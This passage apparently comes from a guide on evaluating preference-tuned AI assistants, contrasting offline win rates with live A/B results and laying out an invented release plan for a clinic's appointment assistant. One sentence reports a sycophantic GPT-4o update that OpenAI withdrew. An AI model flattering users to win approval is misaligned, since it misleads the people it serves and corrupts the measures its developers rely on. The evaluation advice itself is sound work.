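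The live result can contradict an offline win rate even if both are accurate. Suppose 90% of requests to the transit assistant are easy. Both versions complete 95% of these, and raters prefer the new version's warmer replies 63% of the time. On the hard requests, the new version completes 50%, compared with 70% for the old one, and wins 30% of comparisons. Its overall win rate is about 60%, but the share of completed tasks falls from 92.5% to 90.5%. Raters who read single replies also don't wait for slow ones, use the assistant every day, or rely on an answer and find out it was wrong.

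With creative image tools, people's votes also don't always predict what they do next. The evidence for HPSv3 and for the tuned version of FLUX.2-dev came from people choosing between pictures. A designer may prefer the new picture in such a test but still discard it because it doesn't match the rest of a brochure. A live test could record whether people download a picture, how much they edit it, and how many attempts they need. These measures reflect more than quality, since someone may make 20 pictures because they enjoy using the tool.

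An A/B test can also be misleading when the outcome it measures is another form of approval, as happened before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Because the test exposes real people to the new version, developers have to check for dangerous behaviour first.

### A plan for a clinic's appointment assistant

The following example plan and its numbers are invented. A clinic with 12 sites wants to replace its appointment assistant with a preference-tuned version. The assistant writes to patients, speaks to them by phone and shows a map of the site.

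| What the clinic checks | Judge | Sample | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar entry matches the request | A program | 1,000 test conversations | 985 correct |
| Urgent symptoms lead to urgent help | Two clinicians | 300 scripted conversations | No failures |
| Patients like the written replies | Patients, comparing them with the old version's | 400 pairs, one patient for each | A win rate of at least 50%, with ties as half a win |
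| Patients understand the spoken details | Patients, who write down the date, time and place | 400 phone messages, one patient for each | 390 correct |
| The map shows the right site | A program, and staff who know the sites | All 1,000 test bookings and all 12 maps | No wrong site |
| Directions work without the map | People who use screen readers | 30 people | 28 can explain how to reach the entrance |

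The assistant must pass every row. With 985 correct bookings out of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 97.5% and 99.1%. Even with no failures in 300 urgent conversations, the true failure rate could be up to about 1%, so the clinic should also give patients an easy way to reach a person. The win rate has a margin of error of about five points, so if the result is 50%, the new version's true win rate is unlikely to be below 45%. That is enough if the clinic mainly wants to avoid annoying its patients.

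An LLM judge can check all 1,000 test conversations for other faults by answering yes-or-no questions about each one. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) recommends that each question name the actual fact, such as "confirms Tuesday at 10:40" instead of "mentions the time", and that at least one question check that dangerous advice is absent. To test the judge, two receptionists first label 200 of the conversations separately. The clinic uses the judge only if it agrees with each of them about as often as they agree with each other.

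If the assistant also writes in Hindi, professional translators mark the errors in 200 messages. If they find even one major error in a date, or in an instruction such as "don't eat before your blood test", the developers must fix the cause before the release.

The clinic then starts an A/B test with 5% of patients on the new version and moves to an equal split if nothing goes wrong. The main outcome is the share of patients who book without help from staff. With about 6,500 patients per version, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 78%. The clinic also compares missed appointments, repeat calls within two days and complaints. It stops the test after one confirmed failure to act on an urgent symptom, even if the other results are good.

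After release, staff read 100 random conversations a week. If a fault affects 3% of conversations, they have a 95% chance of seeing it in any given week. If it affects 0.3%, the chance is only 26%, so clinicians also read every conversation in which a patient mentions a symptom.
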